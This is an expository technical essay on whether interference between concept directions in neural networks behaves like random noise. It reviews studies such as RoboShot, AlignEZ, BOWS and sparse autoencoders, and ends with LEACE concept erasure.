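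They first tried this on four colours and the concept "square". For each, they collected 100 images from a Google search, discarded unsuitable ones by eye, and compared the images' vectors with the original and averaged text vectors. The averaged vector had a slightly higher cosine similarity with the images in all five cases. The largest increase was for blue, from 0.213 with the original vector to 0.229 with the averaged one. For green, the increase was from 0.237 to 0.241.

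The noise model gives these rises a scale. Suppose that a text vector has a target coefficient of 1 and independent errors with total variance $V$, unrelated to the images. Averaging $n$ such vectors should multiply the cosine by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+V}{1+V/n}}.$$

An estimate that is 45 degrees off has $V = 1$, so averaging many phrases could raise its cosine by up to 41%. The observed rises were between 1.7% and 7.5%. They may have been this small because the original vectors contained little independent noise, or because the related phrases shared most of their errors, which averaging can't remove. Another possible reason is that the related phrases contain less of the target than its own name does. Only this last explanation is consistent with large independent errors.

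Even a large rise would not have shown that the errors are Gaussian. Any independent errors with mean zero and the same variance average out at the same rate. Averaging is a weak test of independence too. If each error has variance $\tau^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is

$$\tau^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

With $r = 0.5$ and 100 phrases, averaging removes almost half of the variance, but another thousand phrases would remove hardly any more. A proper test would increase the number of phrases step by step and check whether the error variance keeps falling in proportion to $1/n$.

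The team then tried averaging on Waterbirds, the benchmark that is the source of the landbird example. Its four groups are the combinations of two kinds of bird and two backgrounds. The team removed only the land and water directions.

| Harmful directions removed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 29.6% |
| Original vectors | 87.1% | 31.5% |
| Averaged vectors | 78.8% | 55.1% |

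Averaging clearly made the removal more effective, but cancelled noise is only one possible reason. An average over phrases related to land may include forests, fields and beaches, and so match more of the photographs' backgrounds than the word "land" does. The improvement would then come from adding relevant content to the direction. The fall in average accuracy fits either explanation, because removing more of the background lowers accuracy on the common groups.

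Adila and colleagues conclude that the partition into harmful, helpful and benign concepts "holds in real scenarios", and that the Gaussian assumption "often holds". Both conclusions go further than the evidence, because the researchers chose the harmful concepts in advance and didn't examine the distribution of any coefficient.

### RoboShot's benchmark results

The evidence that RoboShot works is much better. Worst-group accuracy rose in 22 of the 25 combinations of dataset and model in the main results, which cover nine datasets. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 15.98%, but the plain average over the 25 combinations in its tables is 6.4 percentage points. The largest gain was on Waterbirds with CLIP ViT-B-32, a smaller version of CLIP, where worst-group accuracy rose from 27.9% to 54.4%. The smallest groups in Waterbirds have 642 images, so chance can't explain a gain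 of that size.

The team also tested removal and boosting separately. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was:

| Model | No edit | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | 27.9% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 59.0% | 35.2% | 54.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |

The failure with ALIGN is the most informative result for the noise model. Average accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 50.9%. Adila and colleagues attribute this to their inability to tell the harmful and helpful directions apart, and suggest that such concepts are sometimes "intertwined" in the embedding space.

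Independent noise would rarely make harmful and helpful directions so similar. In the example with 4,096 concepts, 10 of them harmful and 10 helpful, the cosine between a harmful and a helpful direction has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.07. Two directions that nearly coincide must share a large component, and the model has no term for a shared component.

A shared component would also explain why boosting failed to repair the damage. If the two directions were identical, removal would leave nothing along them for boosting to amplify. The worst-group accuracies of 41.6% and 41.0% fit this, but adding boosting lowered average accuracy by another 5.5 points, so the directions can't have been exactly the same. RoboShot did raise ALIGN's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, from 77.2% to 83.4%, so the problem seems to lie with particular concepts in ALIGN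 and not with the model as a whole.

The team also replaced ChatGPT, which had supplied the phrases, with three weaker language models. If weaker models only made the directions noisier, the theorems would imply smaller benefits on average. In 12 combinations of weaker model and dataset, worst-group accuracy rose in six, stayed the same in one and fell in five. The largest fall was on PACS, from 82.1% to 71.9% with phrases from LLaMA. These falls are consistent with the noise model, because a single unlucky direction can do harm even when the average effect is good. But systematic error, from phrases that name the wrong characteristic, seems at least as likely a cause.

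Success on Waterbirds can't confirm the noise model either, because other methods succeed without one. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports the effects of ablating, or disabling, components of image models. In CLIP, this raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 50.7% to 74.6% and on landbirds over water from 53.4% to 74.4%, while accuracy on both common groups fell by about 10 points. RoboShot likewise raises accuracy on the rare groups and lowers it on the common ones. This result requires only that the model stores background information somewhere an edit can change it.

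### AlignEZ and the GPT-4 judge

AlignEZ dates from June 2024, and the results here are from the 2025 revision. Adila and colleagues tested four language models on mathematics and coding, commonsense reasoning, writing, and red-teaming, which uses prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. They sampled 300 prompts for each experiment and used GPT-4 to score the edited and unedited models' answers, shuffling the order each time. The net win is the percentage of prompts on which the edited model scored higher minus the percentage on which it scored lower.

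AlignEZ had a positive net win in 14 of the 16 settings, with an average of 7.2 points. The team compared it with two other editing methods, inference-time intervention (ITI) and contrastive activation addition (CAA), which computed their directions from human preference labels. In the table, the first number in each cell is AlignEZ's net win and the second is the better baseline's.

| Model | Mathematics and coding | Commonsense | Writing | Red-teaming |
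|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 2.6 | 7.5 / 5.7 | −2.2 / −4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 / 0.0 | 7.2 / 23.3 | 4.4 / 1.4 | 3.3 / 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 / 43.0 | 12.1 / 14.3 | 8.7 / 31.0 | 9.2 / 8.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 11.3 / 44.2 | 17.4 / 9.1 | 0.0 / 4.2 | 1.0 / 8.0 |

CAA, a baseline that uses labelled data, did better than AlignEZ in eight settings, six of them with the two largest models. CAA was much less consistent, with gains in only nine settings, but its average net win was slightly higher, at 7.4 points. In the noise model, better data reduces the errors in the directions and so makes the edits more effective. CAA's large gains on mathematics and coding could be an example of this, but CAA also edits the representation differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

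Many of the individual gains are too small to distinguish reliably from chance. With 300 prompts and a winner in three quarters of the comparisons, the standard error of a net win is about 5 points. Only six of AlignEZ's 16 results are more than two standard errors above zero. Some settings may have used fewer prompts. In red-teaming, the baselines' win and loss rates are all whole percentages, which is unlikely with 300 prompts but expected with 100. Still, 14 positive results out of 16 would be very unlikely if the edits did nothing.

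GPT-4's preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality. One of the paper's examples of improvement is a shopping problem whose correct answer is \$280. The unedited model answered \$250, and the edited model answered \$380.

The theorems imply that cleaner directions should work better, which we can roughly check with the paper's data. Adila and colleagues used a separate reward model, a network trained to score answers, to compare the helpful and harmful answers that each language model had written. The helpful answer scored higher in 46% to 74% of pairs, depending on the setting. If better pairs gave cleaner directions, we would expect larger net wins where this percentage was higher. Across the 16 settings, the correlation between this percentage and net wins is only about 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. This doesn't confirm the prediction, but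 it is only weak evidence against it because the tasks differ in many other ways.

As the team generated more answers, the answers became more alike, their quality fell, and the gap between helpful and harmful ones narrowed. Repetitive examples probably repeat the same errors, so more data should stop helping much sooner than it would if the errors were independent, as the model assumes.

The model also predicts that edits will mostly spare concepts unrelated to the task. One experiment is consistent with this. On a test of factual accuracy that checks a language model's claims against Wikipedia, AlignEZ lowered the score of Mistral 7B from 0.458 to 0.452 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.444 to 0.436. But an edit could damage many things besides factual accuracy.

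### Why helpfulness and harmlessness moved together

Adila and colleagues also tried to control two qualities of an answer at once. They estimated separate directions for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in Llama 3.2 3B. For each pair of qualities, they gave one a weight of $\alpha$ and the other $1-\alpha$, and varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Reward models then scored the answers to 300 prompts.

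When weight was shifted between humour and either helpfulness or harmlessness, the scores followed the weights closely. Shifting weight between helpfulness and harmlessness had little effect, which the team attributes to the correlation between their directions.

A simplified version of the edit shows why overlap has this effect. Suppose that we add $\alpha$ times one direction and $1-\alpha$ times another, both of length 1, and that their cosine is $\rho$. The readout along the first direction changes by

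$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho.$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore increases this readout by $0.8(1-\rho)$, which is 0.8 for orthogonal directions but only 0.08 for directions with a cosine of 0.9. When the cosine is that high, the edit raises both qualities by nearly the same amount whatever the weights.

This overlap is evidence against the model's assumption of orthogonal targets with independent errors, under which separately estimated directions should have cosines close to zero. SVD makes the directions within one quality's set orthogonal, so the overlap could only appear between sets for different qualities. Helpfulness and harmlessness may really overlap inside the language model, or both estimates may contain something else that good answers have in common, such as politeness. In either case, more examples of the same kind would not remove the overlap.

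The scoring may have made the problem look worse, because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from two outputs of one reward model, while a separate model scored humour. Two outputs of the same network may rise and fall together even when an answer has changed in only one respect. The overlap between the directions doesn't depend on the reward model, so the scoring can't explain it.

### Later uses of the method

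Adila, Zhang and colleagues (June 2024) also had to deal with correlated directions in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*. Their method, SteerFair, reduces a model's preference for answers in a particular position, such as the first option in a list. They built examples in which the chosen answer was always in the same position and computed one direction for each position. They warned that a few highly correlated directions could dominate a simple average, so they made the directions orthogonal before averaging them. The method then subtracts this average from the outputs of the model's attention layers.

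SteerFair worked well on questions with two options. For LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, the standard deviation of accuracy across answer orders fell from 0.126 to 0.054 on one dataset, while average accuracy stayed at about 71%. The effect was weaker with more options, and Adila and colleagues suspect that this is because the method averages the directions. Averaging can explain the weaker effect without noise, because the average of $m$ orthogonal directions of length 1 contains only $1/m$ of each. The edit therefore subtracts half of each direction with two options but only a fifth with five.

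Directions from one dataset also reduced the bias on another dataset with the same type of question, so they must contain more than the random errors of one sample. But a systematic error could transfer just as easily, so this result doesn't show that the remaining errors are random.

*Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, March 2025), from the Wisconsin group, applied removal and boosting to personalisation. Its method, Chameleon, has a language model write both a personalised and a neutral answer based on a user's history. Chameleon then uses RoboShot's projection formulas to boost a direction computed from the personalised answers and remove one associated with the neutral answers. In predicting which tag a user would give a film, it raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 19.8% to 39.6%.

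The directions behind this result came from the pooled data of 100 users. For new users with no history, accuracy was still 36.3%. If the two sets of users are comparable, more than four fifths of the gain came from something other than the individual's own preferences. The pooled directions may mostly represent what users have in common, or how to choose a sensible tag. Zhang and colleagues present the transfer to new users as a strength, which it is for a practical method. But the noise model assumes that an estimated direction consists of its intended concept plus random errors, and a direction can evidently improve a benchmark score without fitting that description.

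## Is interference in trained models really random?

Interference in trained models is only partly random. Concepts that often occur together tend to get overlapping directions, and the interference between them can help a network detect each one correctly. Most other overlaps are small and may well be arbitrary. Much of the evidence comes from small networks in which researchers choose the concepts.

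### How interference can help

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that when concepts are correlated, the interference on a concept depends on whether that concept is present, whereas the noise models assume the two are independent.

A made-up example with three words in two dimensions shows why. Suppose no text contains both "Christmas" and "Easter", and a text contains "holiday" exactly when it contains one of them. Take the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example, shorten each to a squared length of $\tfrac23$, and reverse the one for "holiday". The inner product between the directions for "Christmas" and "Easter" is then $-\tfrac13$, and the inner product of the "holiday" direction with either of them is $+\tfrac13$.

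In a text with "Christmas" and "holiday", the readout for Christmas gets $\tfrac23$ from its own direction and $\tfrac13$ from holiday, which add up to exactly 1. The readout for Easter gets $-\tfrac13$ from Christmas and $+\tfrac13$ from holiday, which cancel.

| Words in the text | Christmas readout | Easter readout | Holiday readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas, holiday | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easter, holiday | 0 | 1 | 1 |
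| Christmas only | $\tfrac23$ | $-\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ |

Every pair of directions overlaps, yet the readouts are exact for any text that follows the pattern, even without a ReLU. The text in the last row breaks the pattern, and the readout for "holiday" is $\tfrac13$ although the word is absent. A bias of $-\tfrac13$ followed by a ReLU would remove this error, but it would also lower the correct readouts from 1 to $\tfrac23$.

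A noise model would greatly overestimate this network's readout error. Suppose that Christmas and Easter each appear in 10% of texts and holiday in 20%. If the three words occurred independently, the readout for Christmas would have a mean squared error of 0.038, or 42% of the variance of the Christmas coefficient, but with the words' actual pattern of co-occurrence, the error is zero.

The general case starts from a linear autoencoder, which is Elhage and colleagues' toy network without the ReLU. Let $c$ be the list of coefficients, each measured from its average. The best linear network makes the matrix of inner products $W^{T}W$ equal to a projection $P$. This projection keeps the $d$ directions in the space of coefficients along which the data vary most (the principal components) and discards the rest. If the data vary only along those $d$ directions, $P$ leaves $c$ unchanged, so every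 readout is exact and

$$\sum_{j\neq i} c_j\langle w_j, w_i\rangle = \left(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2\right)c_i.$$

The interference adds back exactly the part of the coefficient that the shortened direction $w_i$ loses. The paper calls this constructive interference. Real text also varies a little in the discarded directions, which leaves some error. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress part of that error, so a network can use both mechanisms at once.

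Weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of squared weights, is one of two conditions that favour the constructive arrangement. The squared lengths of the constructive directions add up to $d$, the number of dimensions. If a network instead relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each of the $n$ stored concepts needs a direction of about unit length, so the squared lengths add up to about $n$. With 10,000 concepts and 1,000 dimensions, the penalty is about ten times as large.

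The second condition is a tight bottleneck, meaning far fewer dimensions than concepts. The team showed the effect with 12 artificial concepts whose correlations formed a circle, like those between months. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the concepts in the same circle as a linear network did. From six to ten dimensions, it switched to opposite pairs, presumably because 12 concepts in opposite pairs need six dimensions. With 12 dimensions, each concept had its own dimension.

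### The bag-of-words experiments

Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS) tests the idea on real text. Its vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. The articles were cut into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs, and each chunk became a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words it contained. The toy network had to compress this list into a few hundred or a thousand dimensions and reconstruct it. This setting combines known concepts with the correlations of real language, whereas the features in the 2022 toy data were mostly independent.

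"Christmas" works much as the example suggests. When the team gave the network that word alone, the rebuilt value was 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test chunks containing "Christmas", the other words brought the value closer to 1, and "December" was one of the words that helped. A list of all twelve months did not trigger a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions almost cancelled.

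The reconstruction of "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network could hardly reconstruct the word when it appeared alone, but explained more than half of its variance across real chunks of text. Words that tend to accompany "Beatles" pushed its readout up, and the ReLU and negative bias suppressed the signal when those words appeared without it. The interference on "Beatles" is therefore strongest in texts about related subjects, whereas a noise model with independent coefficients would spread it evenly over all texts.

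To measure how much of the network worked this way, the team took a version with 800 dimensions and tested whether a linear decoder could explain at least half of each word's variance. It could for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. The interference on those 4,073 words need not be random, because a word can benefit from its context and still depend on the ReLU, as "Beatles" does. The remaining words, more than half of the vocabulary, were presumably too rare for the network to reconstruct well.

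### Clusters and circles

Constructive interference also explains some of the shapes found in language models. If words that occur together share directions, words on the same subject should lie close together. With 200 dimensions, the BOWS network grouped words into clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. Within the science cluster, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller groups. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions, but training with weight decay brought them back.

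In the Wikipedia text, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the principal components of the months' coefficients form a circle even before a network is trained on them. The network's directions for the months reproduced this circle. No two of these directions were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance. As the team gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions became nearly orthogonal, while those for Roman numerals kept their ordered shape for longer. How much structure a group of concepts has therefore depends on the number of dimensions available as well as on the data.

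A network can arrange concepts in a neat geometry even when it stores them poorly. Words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still fell into meaningful clusters. The network had learnt which subject each of these words belonged to but could not detect whether the word itself was present.

Not every circle comes from correlations. The team trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. No pair of numbers was more common than another, but the network still arranged the numbers in circles because it computed with their sines and cosines. Another network learnt the relative positions of American cities and stored something close to a map. In both cases the shape comes from quantities the task requires, not from superposition.

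The main weakness of BOWS is that rebuilding a list of words is a much simpler task than predicting text. The team also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which is nearly the same task as rebuilding a list. BOWS therefore shows that the statistics of real text can produce structured interference, but it doesn't measure how much of the interference in a large language model is structured.

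### Interference weights

The best argument for treating interference as noise comes from work on connections between concepts. Researchers want to explain a model's behaviour by listing which concepts in one layer affect which concepts in a later one. They can calculate an effective weight for each pair by following the path from one concept's direction to the other's readout. But if the directions overlap, this weight is usually not zero, even if the connection serves no purpose in the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such apparent connections interference weights and describe them as "essentially noise" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note published by Anthropic.

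The toy network of 2022 gives a simple case. Its task is to copy each concept from input to output, so the only useful connections run from a concept to itself. The effective weights are the entries of

$$U = W^{T}W.$$

For the three unit directions at 120 degrees, the matrix of dot products has 1 in each diagonal entry and $-\tfrac12$ in the other six. Those six are nonzero only because the directions share a plane.

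Olah and colleagues give two main ways to tell real weights from interference weights. One compares each weight with an ideal value, roughly the value it would have if superposition did not constrain the network. The other sets a single weight to zero and measures how much the network's error rises. In the example, zeroing a diagonal entry removes a concept, but zeroing one of the $-\tfrac12$ entries changes nothing as long as only one concept is on, because the ReLU already sets the negative readout to zero.

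The team then trained two networks with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, using different random starting weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The team had stopped training early because that made the results look more like those from a real model. With full training, the interference weights became more structured but still differed between the networks. So the interference weights are random in the sense of Vompa's theorem, meaning that their arrangement could have come out differently.

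Much of the team's thinking about interference weights came from a real model. The earlier Anthropic study *Towards Monosemanticity* examined a one-layer transformer and estimated how strongly each of its concepts promoted each output token. For a concept that responded to Hebrew text, the spread of these weights resembled the toy network's. A comparison of the weights in two models had a similar result. For a concept that responded to base64, a way of writing data as text, the apparently real weights overlapped in size with the spurious ones, so discarding every small weight would also discard some real ones. The resemblance suggests that the same process was at work, but the team did not measure how each weight affected the model's error. That would be impractical in a large model, since ten million concepts have a hundred trillion weights between them.

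Even in the toy networks, the interference weights were not always Gaussian. With very sparse concepts, the weights had an upper limit, which a normal distribution does not have. Another experiment used two sets of 100 concepts, with concepts from different sets never active together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because overlap does no harm between concepts that are never active together. A single variance therefore cannot describe both kinds of pair.

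These results are compatible with BOWS because the two teams sort connections differently. In BOWS, setting the inner product between "December" and "Christmas" to zero would make the reconstruction worse, at least on average, so the error test would count that connection as real. The test assigns helpful overlaps to the real weights, which is partly why the remainder looks like noise. The variance in the noise models covers all the overlaps, helpful or not. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

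### Overlaps that two language models share

If overlaps between unrelated concepts were accidents of training, different language models should have different ones. Gong, Lai and colleagues compared two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, in *Signal in the Noise* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 directions per layer or component, and measured the overlap between two directions by their cosine. They had a language model write a short description of what each direction responded to, and used the similarity of two descriptions to measure how related the concepts were.

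The team looked for pairs with a cosine above 0.4 whose descriptions had little in common, and kept the 459,229 for which the other model had a similar pair. One recurring combination was places and programming-language data types. The team then used two language models to check each pair for a less obvious association, and at least one of them found a plausible link for 27.7% of the pairs.

Gong and colleagues also matched each of 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with a pair that overlapped much less but had equally dissimilar descriptions. When asked which pair was more closely related, a language model picked the strongly overlapping one 64.3% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The descriptions evidently miss some real associations. For example, the team speculates that Beethoven and frustration overlap because many texts discuss his deafness.

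At ICLR 2026, Gong and colleagues stated that superposition in large language models is "NOT random". The size of the overlaps supports this claim, at least when the comparison is with purely random directions. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so random directions would have a typical overlap of 0.044. A cosine of 0.4 is nine times that, and we would expect none among the roughly 500 million pairs in one dictionary. Smaller overlaps also look too large, since 85.5% of the overlaps in one layer were below 0.1, compared with about 98% for random directions.

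The evidence that the two models share their overlaps is weaker. Each model has so many pairs, and the descriptions used to match them are so approximate, that some matches will occur by chance. The 459,229 matching pairs should be compared with the number that would still match after shuffling the descriptions in one model. A component shared by many of a dictionary's directions could also make unrelated concepts overlap in both models.

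The evidence from larger models was mixed. For some types of concept but not others, text associated with overlapping concepts in the small models affected the predictions of Llama and Gemma models more than random text did. For numbers, weakly overlapping concepts affected two of the three larger models slightly more than strongly overlapping ones did.

Gong's finding that models share overlaps is compatible with Olah's finding that overlaps are unrelated between networks. The concepts in Olah's main experiment were independent, so nothing in the data would lead two networks to overlap the same pairs, whereas Pythia and GPT-2 were trained on similar kinds of text. Gong and colleagues also selected the largest overlaps, and the millions of small ones may still differ arbitrarily from model to model.

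### Checking readouts for Gaussian noise

A readout adds up many overlaps, so their size doesn't show whether interference is Gaussian. A more direct test is to record the readout for one concept direction in a trained model, at many tokens from texts in which people agree that the concept is absent. Apart from a constant offset, these readouts are all interference, so they should follow a bell curve if the Gaussian model is right.

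Kurtosis is a useful summary because it equals 3 for a Gaussian and rises when only a few concepts contribute. With $N$ independent readouts from a normal distribution, the measured kurtosis has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/N}$. Ten thousand readouts give a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect the kurtosis of 3.15 that the earlier formula predicts for 20 active on-off concepts. For 64 active concepts, the formula predicts 3.05, and distinguishing that from 3 would take about 100,000 readouts. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so real text would require more readouts.

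A readout along a random direction is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it is close to Gaussian for most data, structured or not. A test of whether interference is Gaussian therefore has to use concept directions. Differences in length between representations also raise the kurtosis by themselves. For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same mean, one with twice the variance of the other, has a kurtosis of 3.33, compared with 3 for a single normal distribution.

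Testing only texts without the concept would also miss constructive interference. In the holiday example, the interference on "Christmas" is zero whenever the word is absent and $\tfrac13$ whenever it is present. One should therefore repeat the measurement on texts that contain the concept to a known degree and check whether the interference rises with the coefficient.

The covariance between readouts tests the independence of the coefficients. If they are independent, the readouts along $w_i$ and $w_k$ have covariance

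$$\sum_j \text{Var}(c_j)\,\langle w_j, w_i\rangle\langle w_j, w_k\rangle.$$

The noise model usually predicts a nonzero covariance between two readouts, so finding that they vary together is not enough to reject the model. The measured covariance has to differ from the predicted one, and calculating the prediction requires estimates of all the directions and coefficients.

The kurtosis of the coefficients also matters. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and others that uses a different error formula from Elhage's. In this model, concepts share dimensions only if their coefficients have a kurtosis above 3. An on-off concept meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time. Gaussian coefficients have a kurtosis of exactly 3, so sharing dimensions has no benefit in this model.

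### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

The closest published measurements concern the part of a representation that sparse autoencoders fail to capture. A sparse autoencoder turns a representation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, called latents, and rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

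The function $\sigma$ sets most of the latents to zero, for example by keeping only the 50 largest. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the biases to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ while only a few latents are active. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary. Each column is an estimated concept direction, and the latent that multiplies it is the estimated coefficient. The remainder $e = h - \hat h$ adds $\langle e, w\rangle$ to the readout along any direction $w$.

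If the remainder that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct were pure noise, its size should be hard to predict. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted linear predictors on 150,000 representations and checked them on another 97,000. The predictors accounted for 70 to 95% of the variance in the remainder's squared length using only the representation, but less in the first and last few layers.

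This is strong evidence against the simplest noise model. Suppose that $e$ is independent of the rest of the representation, and that $e$ and $-e$ are equally likely. Its squared length is then uncorrelated with every entry of $h$, because reversing $e$ flips the sign of its contribution to $h$ without changing its length. A linear prediction of the squared length from $h$ would therefore explain 0% of the variance. If $e$ is instead a sum of concepts that the dictionary missed, and these are on-off and nearly orthogonal, its squared length is roughly the number of active concepts, which a linear formula can estimate.

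Gaussian noise could still pass this test if its variance depended on the text, for instance if it were larger in computer code than in prose. Engels and colleagues found that in most layers the full representation was a better predictor than the token's identity, the representation's length or the model's own prediction error. That rules out a few simple versions of this explanation.

They could also predict the remainder itself, though less well, explaining 15 to 72% of its variance. But even independent noise would be partly predictable from $h$, because the remainder is part of $h$. If noise makes up 31% of the variance in every direction, a linear prediction explains 31% of the noise's variance. For one dictionary of about 16,000 latents in Gemma 2 9B, the remainder makes up about 31% of the total variance according to the team's fitted curve, but a linear prediction explained roughly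 half of the remainder's variance. The excess suggests that the remainder is concentrated in directions that the dictionary covers poorly, but noise could also be concentrated in those directions.

The part that the linear prediction misses is a better candidate for noise. Its length was harder to predict, and a new sparse autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. In some middle layers, its size stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents was fixed. Yet the language model evidently relies on this part to some extent, because putting it back into the model's representations improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

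In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Gao and others compared real representations with artificial Gaussian data. In the fitted curves, doubling the number of latents cut the reducible part of the error by about 16% for GPT-2 Small, but only about 3% for the Gaussian data. Representations as a whole are therefore far from Gaussian. They may still contain a Gaussian component, since the error for GPT-2 Small seemed to level off above zero as the number of latents grew.

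### How the dictionary changes the answer

All these measurements depend on the dictionary. Engels and colleagues could predict less of the remainder when the dictionary had more latents or more of them were active at once, so a larger dictionary makes the remainder look more random. However, the remainder's length became more predictable when more latents were active.

A dictionary can also rebuild representations fairly well with the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and others with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the true directions. Overlaps between the directions they learned would therefore give almost no information about overlaps between the true ones. A third type recovered 99.9% of the true directions from the same kind of data.

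The number of active latents also affects the directions. Shi and colleagues note that a dictionary with too few active latents tends to merge correlated concepts into one direction. Merging "December" and "Christmas" would hide the kind of interference that was helpful in BOWS. Splitting one concept into several similar directions would create large overlaps that the model may not have. Enforcing sparsity also pushes the estimated coefficients towards a few large values, which raises their kurtosis regardless of how the true coefficients are distributed.

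Autoencoders can score well on the usual tests and still have these problems. The autoencoders with nearly random directions mentioned earlier scored 0.87 on a test of how well short descriptions predict when latents are active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Yet the overlaps between random directions follow the $1/d$ formula by construction, whatever the language model has learnt.

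## What follows for adding or removing a concept direction?

An edit has small side effects if the errors in its estimated direction are independent, because most of the errors cancel. Errors with a common cause can add up instead. Independence matters less for the concept that the edit targets. For a single direction, the bound on the average share of a harmful concept left after removal stays the same when the errors are correlated, provided that any set of errors is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed.

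### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose we add an estimated direction to a representation. The concepts are orthonormal, and the direction has an error of size 0.05 on each of 100 benign concepts. If a token's output vector gives each of these concepts a weight of 0.1, each error shifts the token's score by $0.05\times 0.1 = 0.005$, up or down.

The total shift has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}\times 0.005 = 0.05$ if the signs of the errors are independent, and is $100\times 0.005 = 0.5$ if all the errors have the same sign. With errors and weights of a fixed size, the standard deviation in the first case grows with the square root of the number of concepts, while the shift in the second case grows in proportion to that number.

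If every pair of errors among $n$ concepts has correlation $r$, the standard deviation of the shift is $0.005\sqrt{n(1+(n-1)r)}$, so even a weak correlation matters when $n$ is large.

| Benign concepts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.01 | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 50 |

Errors of the same sign are the most harmful here because all the output weights are positive. If half of the weights were negative, the same errors would cancel exactly. In general, errors are most harmful when their signs match those of the weights.

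Such errors are plausible because the good answers used to derive a direction for helpfulness may also be longer, more polite and more detailed. All of these concepts then enter the direction with a positive sign. Words that occur together also share directions, as they did in the BOWS network, so a direction for one word may contain some of the others.

### Using the full covariance matrix

The covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$ contains the variance of each error and the covariance of each pair of errors. If $u$ is the vector of output weights, the variance of the shift is $u^{T}\Sigma_e u$. If the errors are independent and have equal variance $\tau^2$, this reduces to $\tau^2\lVert u\rVert^2$, which gives the square-root rule.

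The covariance matrix describes only variation around the average error. An error of $+0.05$ that appears in every estimate has zero variance, but it still shifts the output. The average squared side effect is therefore $u^{T}\Sigma_e u$ plus the square of the average shift.

Researchers can't calculate $\Sigma_e$ because they don't know the true directions, but they can measure $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the representations. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which uses $\Sigma$ to remove a concept while changing the representation as little as possible.

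LEACE starts from labelled examples. Take a concept that is either present or absent, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the average representations of the two groups. LEACE aims to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the label better than a constant guess. This holds exactly when the two groups have the same average. One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For the usual convex measures of error, a linear classifier's average error on a group is at least its error on the group's average, so if the two groups have the same average, the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

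Many edits give the groups the same average, including ordinary removal of $\delta$. LEACE chooses the one with the smallest average squared change, in three steps:

1. It whitens the representations, meaning that it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. It finds the projection on the direction that separates the groups.
3. It reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original representation.

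For a concept with two values and an invertible $\Sigma$, the steps reduce to

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\langle x-\mu,\ \Sigma^{-1}\delta\rangle}{\langle \delta,\ \Sigma^{-1}\delta\rangle}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the average representation. Ordinary removal also subtracts a multiple of $\delta$, but it determines the amount from the readout along $\delta$, whereas LEACE uses a readout along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

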